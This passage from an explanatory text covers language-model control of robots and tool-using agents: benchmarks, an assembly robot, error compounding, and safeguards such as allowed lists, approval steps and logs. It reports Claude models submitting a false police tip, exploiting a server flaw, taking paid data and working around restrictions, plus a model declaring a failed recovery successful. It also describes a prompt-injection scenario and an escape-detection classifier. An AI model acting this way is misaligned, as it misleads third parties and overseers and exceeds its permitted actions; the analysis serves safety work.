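| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Find the sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Find an apple | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The robot looks for the sponge first. Once it reaches the sponge, picking it up becomes feasible and gets the highest score. The language model never plans the arm's movements, because each skill has its own trained controller. But the robot can perform only the skills on the list, and a poor estimate of usefulness can make it go to the wrong object.

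Newer models also make that kind of mistake. In *Beyond APIs* (June 2026), Ma, Zhou and colleagues showed 13 models pictures of workshops, kitchens and similar places, and asked them to choose the right hand tools for a job and put them in order. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 21.0% of its answers completely correct. It scored 34.5% when a job needed two tools and 0.5% when it needed six or more. Between 42% and 61% of the models' errors involved choosing a tool with a similar function. The test is hard, since a human annotator scored only 38% overall, though the same person reached 75% on the most familiar jobs.

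Code as Policies had the language model write a short program instead of choosing from a list. A request to put the red blocks in a bowl might produce something like this:

```python
bowl = find("bowl")
for block in find_all("red block"):
    pick_and_place(block, bowl)
```

A vision system runs the two "find" functions, and a motion controller runs `pick_and_place`. The model can combine these functions in ways the programmers did not list in advance, using loops and conditions such as "if the bowl is full". However, this program never checks whether a block landed in the bowl, so if the first one bounces out, the loop moves on to the second.

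Carnegie Mellon's MHS laboratory currently uses a similar system, in which an agent coordinates a robot arm, a liquid handler, a plate reader and cameras connected to three computers. noze explains that the arm has no API. Its scheduling program monitors a folder for job files, so the agent moves the arm by placing a file there. In one experiment, the highest drug concentration was too strong for a usable measurement, so the agent repeated the run on a fresh plate with a lower range of concentrations. Anthropic says the laboratory now does such experiments about three times faster.

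The researchers also created six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and a disconnected camera. The system stopped all six jobs before any device moved. Six tests are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they cover errors that checking the job file alone would miss.

### MIT's chair-building robot

A robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) builds simple furniture from a typed request. Kyaw, Gupta and colleagues, in *Text to Robotic Assembly of Multi Component Objects using 3D Generative AI*, describe each step from the words to the finished object:

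1. A user types "I want a chair", and an image-and-shape generator from the software company Autodesk produces a mesh.
2. Software divides the mesh into blocks the size of the robot's prefabricated frame parts.
3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the request and a picture of the mesh, and names the parts that need flat panels. For the chair, it answers "seat, backrest".
4. Software numbers the outer faces of the blocks, leaving out those that the arm might not reach. Gemini matches its answer to the numbers, in this case 4 and 6.
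5. Software lists the position and type of every part and sorts the list from bottom to top, so that each part connects to the one before it.
6. A robot arm takes frame parts from a conveyor belt and panels from a stack, and puts each one in its listed position.

The user can correct the design before assembly, for example by asking for panels on the backrest but not the seat (Zewe, 2025, *Robot, make me a chair*). People can also take the furniture apart and reuse the pieces.

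Gemini decides only where the panels go. To test its choices, Kyaw and colleagues showed 32 people designs for five objects and asked which panel layouts were acceptable. Participants accepted Gemini's layouts 90.6% of the time, those from a rule that covered every upward-facing surface 59.4% of the time, and random ones 2.5% of the time. Every participant accepted both Gemini's and the rule's layouts for the table and shelf. For the chair, 96.9% accepted Gemini's layout but only 18.8% accepted the rule's, because it left the backrest open. Participants could accept several layouts for the same object, so they were not choosing a favorite, although Zewe writes that people "preferred" Gemini's designs.

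The study measured opinions of the designs and did not count how often the robot built them successfully. The published assembly routine moves the gripper above a part, lowers it, closes it, lifts the part, carries it to its position and lets go. The routine then reports that the part is "successfully placed" without checking. That can work when parts always arrive in the same place and fit together easily. If a panel slipped, the routine as written would continue building despite the gap.

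### W2W-Bench

In October 2026 Dai and colleagues published W2W-Bench, a test of whether models can notice and correct such errors. It has 11 families of tasks, with 10 to 30 cases for each system (a particular model running in a particular host program).

The abstract describes host programs "connected to real-world components including robotic arms, cameras, and sensors". According to the appendices, however, nine task families ran in simulated or computer-rendered scenes, and the other two used stored documents and patient records. The results therefore show how models respond to simulated devices, but not how they handle physical faults such as worn motors and loose cables.

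| Task family | Environment | Scoring | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing an identity document | Simulated | All or nothing | 95% |
| Scanning a 3D object | Simulated | Partial credit | 78% |
| Recognising a partly hidden object | Simulated | All or nothing | 80% |
| Answering questions about a 20-page document | Stored data | Partial credit | 73% |
| Diagnosing a patient from changing measurements | Stored data | All or nothing | 73% |
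| Controlling household devices | Simulated | Partial credit | 99% |
| Filming a product | Simulated | All or nothing | 70% |
| Building a given LEGO structure | Simulated | All or nothing | 50% |
| Running a biology experiment | Simulated | Partial credit | 85% |
| Designing a LEGO structure for a purpose | Simulated | All or nothing | 80% |
| Playing tabletop games with a robot | Simulated | Partial credit | 46% |

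The main comparison covered five models and five host programs in 12 combinations. Codex CLI comes from OpenAI and Claude Code from Anthropic, while Pi, Hermes and Factory Droid can run models from different companies. Each cell below gives the household score followed by the LEGO-building score, in per cent:

| Model | Codex CLI | Claude Code | Pi | Hermes | Factory Droid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
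| GPT-6 Astra | 92 / 50 | – | 99 / 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 / 10 | – | 93 / 13 | 67 / 0 | 61 / 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92 / 0 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 / 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 94 / 25 | 91 / 0 | 75 / 0 | 45 / 0 |

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the best average rank across all 11 families, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Pi. Dai and colleagues also tried an open model, Qwen 3.8 Max, in Pi on four families. It scored 80% at recognising objects and 88% with household devices, but failed every case in both LEGO families.

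#### Household devices and LEGO bricks

GPT-6 Astra's best household score was 99%, and its best LEGO-building score was 50%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. In the household tasks, the result counts for 45 points, safety for 25, timing for 20, and recovery and error-free running for 10 each. If a task includes all five categories, a system that misses every timing requirement but does everything else correctly still scores

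(110 − 20) ÷ 110 ≈ 82%.

A LEGO case scores zero unless every brick is within 3 mm and 10 degrees of its correct position, every connection is sound and the finished structure stands on its own.

The tasks also differ in more than how they are scored. A household command names a device and a value, and the simulator carries it out exactly. To place a brick, the model has to judge the position from camera images, choose how the arm should approach and grip, and check whether the studs have locked. Dai and colleagues found that models often failed to notice errors of a few millimetres, even with views from several angles, and left bricks overlapping instead of connected.

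The host program had a large effect on scores. GPT-6 Astra's LEGO score fell from 50% in Codex CLI to 10% in Pi, although its household score was higher in Pi. Claude Opus 5 scored 94% on household tasks in Claude Code but only 45% in Factory Droid. Dai and colleagues do not isolate the reasons, but some household tasks in Pi stopped because requests to the model failed, and in Hermes the model sometimes never scheduled the actions it needed. A buyer who knows only which model a robot uses therefore cannot predict much about its performance.

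The exact gaps are uncertain because there were few cases. If each system attempted 20 LEGO structures, GPT-6 Astra completed ten in Codex CLI and two in Pi, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If each attempted ten, it completed five and one, and chance could reasonably explain the difference. In the patient task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.7% when it chose how long to observe and 53.3% with a fixed nine-hour period, a difference of one patient in a set of 30 cases.

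#### When a brick moves

Dai and colleagues also looked at what the models did when bricks slipped or fell during assembly. GPT-6 Astra recovered in four of ten cases. In one case, a support brick fell off the platform, and the model retrieved it, adjusted the spacing and continued. In another, a two-brick structure had drifted about 21 mm, but the model treated the drift as minor settling and kept using the old coordinates.

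Claude Opus 5 recovered in five cases. Once, it put a displaced base brick back upside down and kept stacking layers on it. Another time, the supports had moved by about 7 cm, but the model declared the recovery successful and planned to place the next brick at their old position. The published counts should total ten for each model but add up to 11 for Opus 5 and six for GPT-6 Astra, so the examples are more informative than the percentages.

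The models used both arms in 15 of 50 cases and failed in seven of those. GPT-6 Astra's two failures were collisions between the arms. In four of Opus 5's five failures, one arm did not hold or align a piece properly while the other worked on it, and in the fifth the arms acted in the wrong order. Software that plans paths for both arms together could prevent many of the collisions, but the model would still have to decide which arm should hold the piece and when to let go.

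## Wrong actions and the safeguards around them

Some wrong actions are the model's own mistakes, as when Claude Opus 5 stacked bricks on an upside-down base. Agents can also do harm because a tool is faulty, someone has planted misleading text where the model will read it, or the user intends harm.

### Four causes of one flood

Suppose an agent controls a garden's watering system and makes this call:

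```json
{"name": "open_valve", "arguments": {"valve": 2, "duration": 600}}
```

Valve 2 is beside the house. It stays open for 600 minutes, and water gets into the cellar. Any of four causes could have produced the call:

| Cause | What led to the call | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the request | The user wanted to fill the pond, which takes ten hours, and the model picked the wrong valve | Names such as "pond" and "house bed" instead of numbers |
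| The tool was faulty or badly described | The user wanted ten minutes of watering, and the description gave the unit as seconds, but the valve counts minutes | A correct description |
| Outside text misled the model (prompt injection) | A web page on garden care contained an instruction to AI assistants to open valve 2 for ten hours | No access to the valves for an agent that reads web pages |
| The user intended harm | A tenant who was moving out wanted to flood the landlord's cellar | A time limit in the valve that the tenant cannot change |

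The call is the same in every row, so the owner could not work out what to fix from a record of the call alone. A better description would not stop a vengeful tenant, and a model that refuses malicious requests would still act on a wrong unit.

Prompt injection is possible because a model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' output as text in one context. Developers train models to follow the user and to treat web pages and emails as information, but a trained model may still mistake that information for instructions. Misleading text can come from anything the model reads, including a scanned letter. An attacker can also put it in a tool's description, which security researchers call tool poisoning. The wrong unit for the valve could therefore be a typing error or an attack, and the owner could not tell which from the description.

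The possible harm depends on which tools the agent has. An agent that can only read web pages can pass on bad advice. A stranger's text on a web page can cause a water valve to open only if the tool that reads pages is connected to the one that opens valves. Schneier and Sanders warned about such combinations of tools.

### How errors add up

Even without an attacker, an agent that takes several steps has several chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all n of them succeed with probability pⁿ. For six steps at 95%, that is

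0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

About one run in four contains at least one error, although each step looks reliable. To get all six steps right 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.15% of the time.

Independence means that an error in one step makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Agents often break this assumption because later steps reuse earlier results. If the model copies the wrong address from a file, the letter, the envelope and the tracking request can all be wrong together. With each step still at 95%, the result for the whole run depends on how the errors coincide:

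| How errors in the six steps are related | Chance that all six succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent | 74% |
| Always all together, from one shared cause | 95% |
| Never two in the same run | 70% |

When errors share a cause, perfect batches are more common but failures are larger. Suppose an agent writes batches of 1,000 letters and each letter has a 5% chance of stating the wrong amount, so that an average of 50 per batch are wrong. If the errors are independent, nearly every batch contains roughly 50 wrong letters. If all the letters take the amount from one template, 95% of batches are perfect and 5% are wrong throughout. Reading one letter before posting would reveal a bad template, but it has only a 5% chance of finding an error if the errors are independent.

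A check lowers the error rate at each step. If it finds 80% of the errors and the agent corrects them, the rate falls from 5% to 1%, and about 94% of six-step runs finish without an error (0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94). But if the check also rejects 5% of correct calls, it will interrupt about 26% of the six-step runs in which nothing was wrong.

A check has to happen before the action can cause harm. The early steps of a 3D print produce only files, so a person with time for only one check should make it just before printing starts.

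A check works better if it uses different information from the step it checks. A separate program that measured positions would have been more likely to detect the shifted supports in Claude Opus 5's LEGO structure, because it would not have relied on the model's reading of the scene.

### An early study of ChatGPT plugins

Security researchers began to classify these dangers soon after plugins appeared. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined 268 plugins from OpenAI's store as of 6 June 2023, along with a few later ones. They assumed that plugins, users and the ChatGPT platform could each harm the others. They listed possible attacks, drawing partly on earlier research on websites, phone apps and household devices, and read the plugins' manifests and OpenAPI specifications. They installed any plugin that seemed capable of one of the attacks and tested it in ChatGPT.

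The study found numerous plugins that could let their developers attack users. It wasn't designed to detect actual attacks, so it can't show how often they occurred.

OpenAI required plugin developers to add a confirmation step for requests that might change a user's data, such as POST requests, and said it would remove plugins that changed. Iqbal and colleagues considered these rules insufficient and cited signs that OpenAI did not fully enforce them.

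The type of a request does not always show whether it needs the user's confirmation. The manifest for KAYAK's plugin described searches for flights, places to stay and rental cars. These searches change nothing for the traveller, but the flight search used POST. If OpenAI had required confirmation for every POST request, users would have had to approve each flight search.

### Approval steps in 1,723 MCP applications

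With MCP, the maker of the AI application largely decides whether a person has to approve a tool call. Stein had counted the available tools, and in July 2026 *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined the applications that call them, using 1,723 open-source examples from GitHub.

The researchers ran 46 searches, dropped very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, and used GPT-5 to pick out the applications from nearly 7,000 candidates. They read 50 applications to define the categories, then used GPT-5 mini to classify the full set based on the most relevant files in each. They checked 30 randomly chosen applications by hand and agreed with 96.5% of the labels.

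| Control | What it does | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records at least some tool activity | 90.8% |
| Allowed list | Runs only the tools or servers that the user has enabled | 77.2% |
| Approval step | Holds a call until the user agrees | 37.2% |

In the other 62.8%, the model's call was enough to run any enabled tool. The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, was a log and an allowed list without an approval step. A further 20.0% had neither an allowed list nor an approval step, and some of these kept no log. NextChat, for example, passed the model's call straight to the tool and recorded it, whereas ChatMCP displayed a box that stayed open until the user chose to allow or cancel.

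Majeed and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, in which a programmer writes each call to an outside component into the code, where a reviewer can find it before anything runs. With MCP, the model chooses the calls while the application runs, so the call itself is the natural place to intervene. Automatic audits are also difficult because applications keep their lists of servers under many file names. The most common name, "mcp.json", appeared in only 30.7% of the applications that used a file.

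The 62.8% is worrying for tools that move or make things, but it is a share of applications, not of people whose agents act without approval. The study weighted obscure and popular applications equally and didn't cover private company software. Nearly a third of the applications were testing tools for developers or programs that manage MCP servers, which may have less need for an approval step. Applications whose enabled tools only read data may not need one either.

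The 37.2% figure may overstate how much people oversee their agents. The 5ire application counts as having an approval step, but users can answer "always", after which further calls to that tool need no approval.

### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers real cases in which Claude models took actions on outside websites and servers during tests and the company's own work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case in detail.

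On the night of 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Claude wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and added that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. The website had no description of a perpetrator. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

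Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, open accounts, give personal data, buy anything or send anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and notified the police in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

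Of the four causes, a misread request fits best, because the form worked as intended, there is no sign that anybody planted text for Claude to find, and Anthropic did not want to deceive the police. According to Anthropic, Claude seems to have been producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The police still received a false statement that appeared to come from a witness.

Claude also submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before the final step. In other cases, it exploited a software flaw on a university's server after failing to reach a tool it needed, and took data from a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Claude seems to have understood what these tasks were for, but it misjudged which methods were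 acceptable, and users rarely spell those out.

Claude had met no obstacle, so persistence does not explain the police tip, and training a model to stop at obstacles would probably not have prevented it.

Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and it began changing Claude's training and moving its internal agents to more closely controlled systems. It also accepted that training alone was not yet enough of a safeguard.

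Anthropic's new blocking software stopped every reported case in a retest. This is only modest evidence that it will stop new cases, because the company already knew what the reported ones looked like.

Nobody outside Anthropic can work out how common such actions are, because the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs that contained one (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Its review of past runs began in July with cybersecurity tests and only later covered tests with deliberate internet access, which may be why the police tip went unnoticed for ten weeks. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

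### What each safeguard stops and costs

For the garden, the main safeguards might look like this:

| Safeguard | In the garden | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | The agent can read the soil sensors but cannot open valves | Somebody else has to do the watering |
| Allowed list | The agent can open valves 3 and 4 for up to 20 minutes | The owner has to change the list to fill the pond |
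| Dry run | The program shows which valves would open and how much water they would use | Extra time, and no warning of a cracked pipe |
| Spending limit | The agent can use 500 litres a day | The plants may go short in a heatwave |
| Approval step | The owner has to agree before a valve opens | The owner's attention, and dry plants if nobody answers |
| Log | The program records each request, call and result | Storage, privacy and the time to read it |
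| Check by the receiving service | The valve closes after 30 minutes whatever the agent requested | It also blocks reasonable requests that its maker did not foresee |

#### Permissions and allowed lists

Removing a tool protects against most causes of harm, because an agent that has no access to a valve can't open it by mistake or on the instructions of a malicious web page. It also stops a malicious user if somebody else controls the permissions. But it makes the agent less useful, and a missing tool can sometimes create a danger, as with the shutdown command that Jadhav and colleagues withheld from GPT-4o.

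An allowed list permits only the operations on it, while a ban list permits everything not on it. Anthropic's instructions for the web test worked as a ban list, and they didn't cover forms. If an allowed list had let Claude only read pages and follow links, the tip would have failed even if nobody had thought of police forms in advance. But the list would also have ruled out many of the realistic tasks the test was meant to produce, unless somebody found harmless forms and added them one by one.

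Those instructions also worked only if the model followed them. A list in the host program or the tool is a stronger safeguard, because the software can refuse a call whatever the model writes. Lydon's printer server does this with raw printer codes. The list needs to limit inputs as well as commands, since a model allowed to open a valve for any length of time could flood a cellar.

#### Dry runs and spending limits

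A *dry run* goes through an action without carrying out the part that changes anything, and reports what would have happened. A slicer's preview is a dry run of a print, and a mail service's quote is a partial one for a letter. Dry runs help catch misread requests and wrong units. At 15 litres a minute, the garden program would report that valve 2 was about to release 9,000 litres, which looks much more alarming than a duration of 600.

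A dry run can't find a fault that exists only in the machine, and conditions can change before the real run. The host program should at least save the call it tested and run that exact call, because the model may change it if it writes it again.

The software around the model has to make a dry run harmless. In the Philadelphia case, Claude wrote sample text on a live website. If the test had used saved copies of web pages, the same form would have had no effect outside the test. Anthropic's move to offline evaluations provides this protection, but saved pages are less like the websites users will send Claude to, so the tests may miss problems that appear on live sites.

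A spending limit on other paid actions, like one on mail, stops a runaway loop but not a single harmful action. Free actions need a rate limit instead, which caps how many the agent can take in an hour or a day. Iqbal and colleagues note that OpenAI suggested rate limits to plugin developers in 2023. Neither limit would have stopped the police tip, which was a single free action.

#### Approval steps

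An approval step is good at catching a misread request, because the user knows what they meant. It does not protect against a user who wants the harm, and it fails to catch a wrong description if the program repeats the error when it asks for approval. For example, an owner who reads "valve 2, 600 seconds" will see the ten minutes they asked for and agree.

Some tools rely on a confirmation field that the model fills in itself, like PostAgent's "userConfirmed". Suppose the tenant reads a draft letter and replies, "Good, but make it more polite." The model might take this as approval, rewrite the letter, set the field to true and order the mailing. The tenant has never read the version that goes to the printer, but the mail service receives the same "true" as after a real approval.

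Better evidence of approval has to come through a channel that the model can't write to, such as a button in the host program or the mail service's own payment page. The software also has to tie the approval to one exact call, with a specific document, recipient and price, and ask again if any of them changes. Even then, a click shows only that somebody with access to the screen agreed, and that person may not have read the letter.

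People are less likely to read approval requests carefully when they get many of them. If an agent asks 200 times a week and one call is wrong, a person who approves every request without reading it makes the right decision 99.5% of the time. Finding that one mistake by reading each request for 20 seconds would take 67 minutes a week. Many people already click through cookie notices without reading them.

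It is harder to say how strong this effect is with agents, because Majeed and colleagues counted approval steps in code and did not observe the people who respond to them. But the "always" option in 5ire suggests its developers expected users to tire of being asked for approval.

The obvious remedy is to ask the owner only about actions that matter. If 10 of the 200 calls would be hard to undo, the owner could read those in about three minutes. Waghmare and Sufi's scale could help to pick out those 10 if the tools are labelled correctly. For a batch of similar letters, the owner could approve the template and the list of recipients once, then read a few finished letters to check the template.

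#### Logs and checks by the receiving service

A log can help prevent harm only if somebody reads it in time. Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing records of past runs, weeks or months after some of the actions. A log would need to include the call, its result, the tool's description at the time and the text the model had read to distinguish the four causes of the garden flood. That could mean storing private letters, addresses and web pages, which would then need protection.

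Software can check tool calls as they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than a later review, but it catches only what its designers anticipated. It would probably have let the police tip through, because internet access was part of that test and an ordinary web form does not look like an escape.

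The receiving service has the last chance to stop a call. It can refuse to print duplicate letters, filter out listings for bulk fake accounts, or close a valve after 30 minutes. These checks apply to every caller, including agents without safeguards of their own and users who would approve anything. But a service usually receives only the request, without the conversation behind it, so a mail company can't tell from a polite letter that the tenant never approved the final wording.

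In Philadelphia, the spam mark was the only safeguard that kept the tip from investigators. If the website marked it because the contact fields were empty, the same filter would discard tips from real witnesses who wanted to stay anonymous. The police had not chosen to take part in Anthropic's test, but they had to search their records and find out what had happened to the tip.
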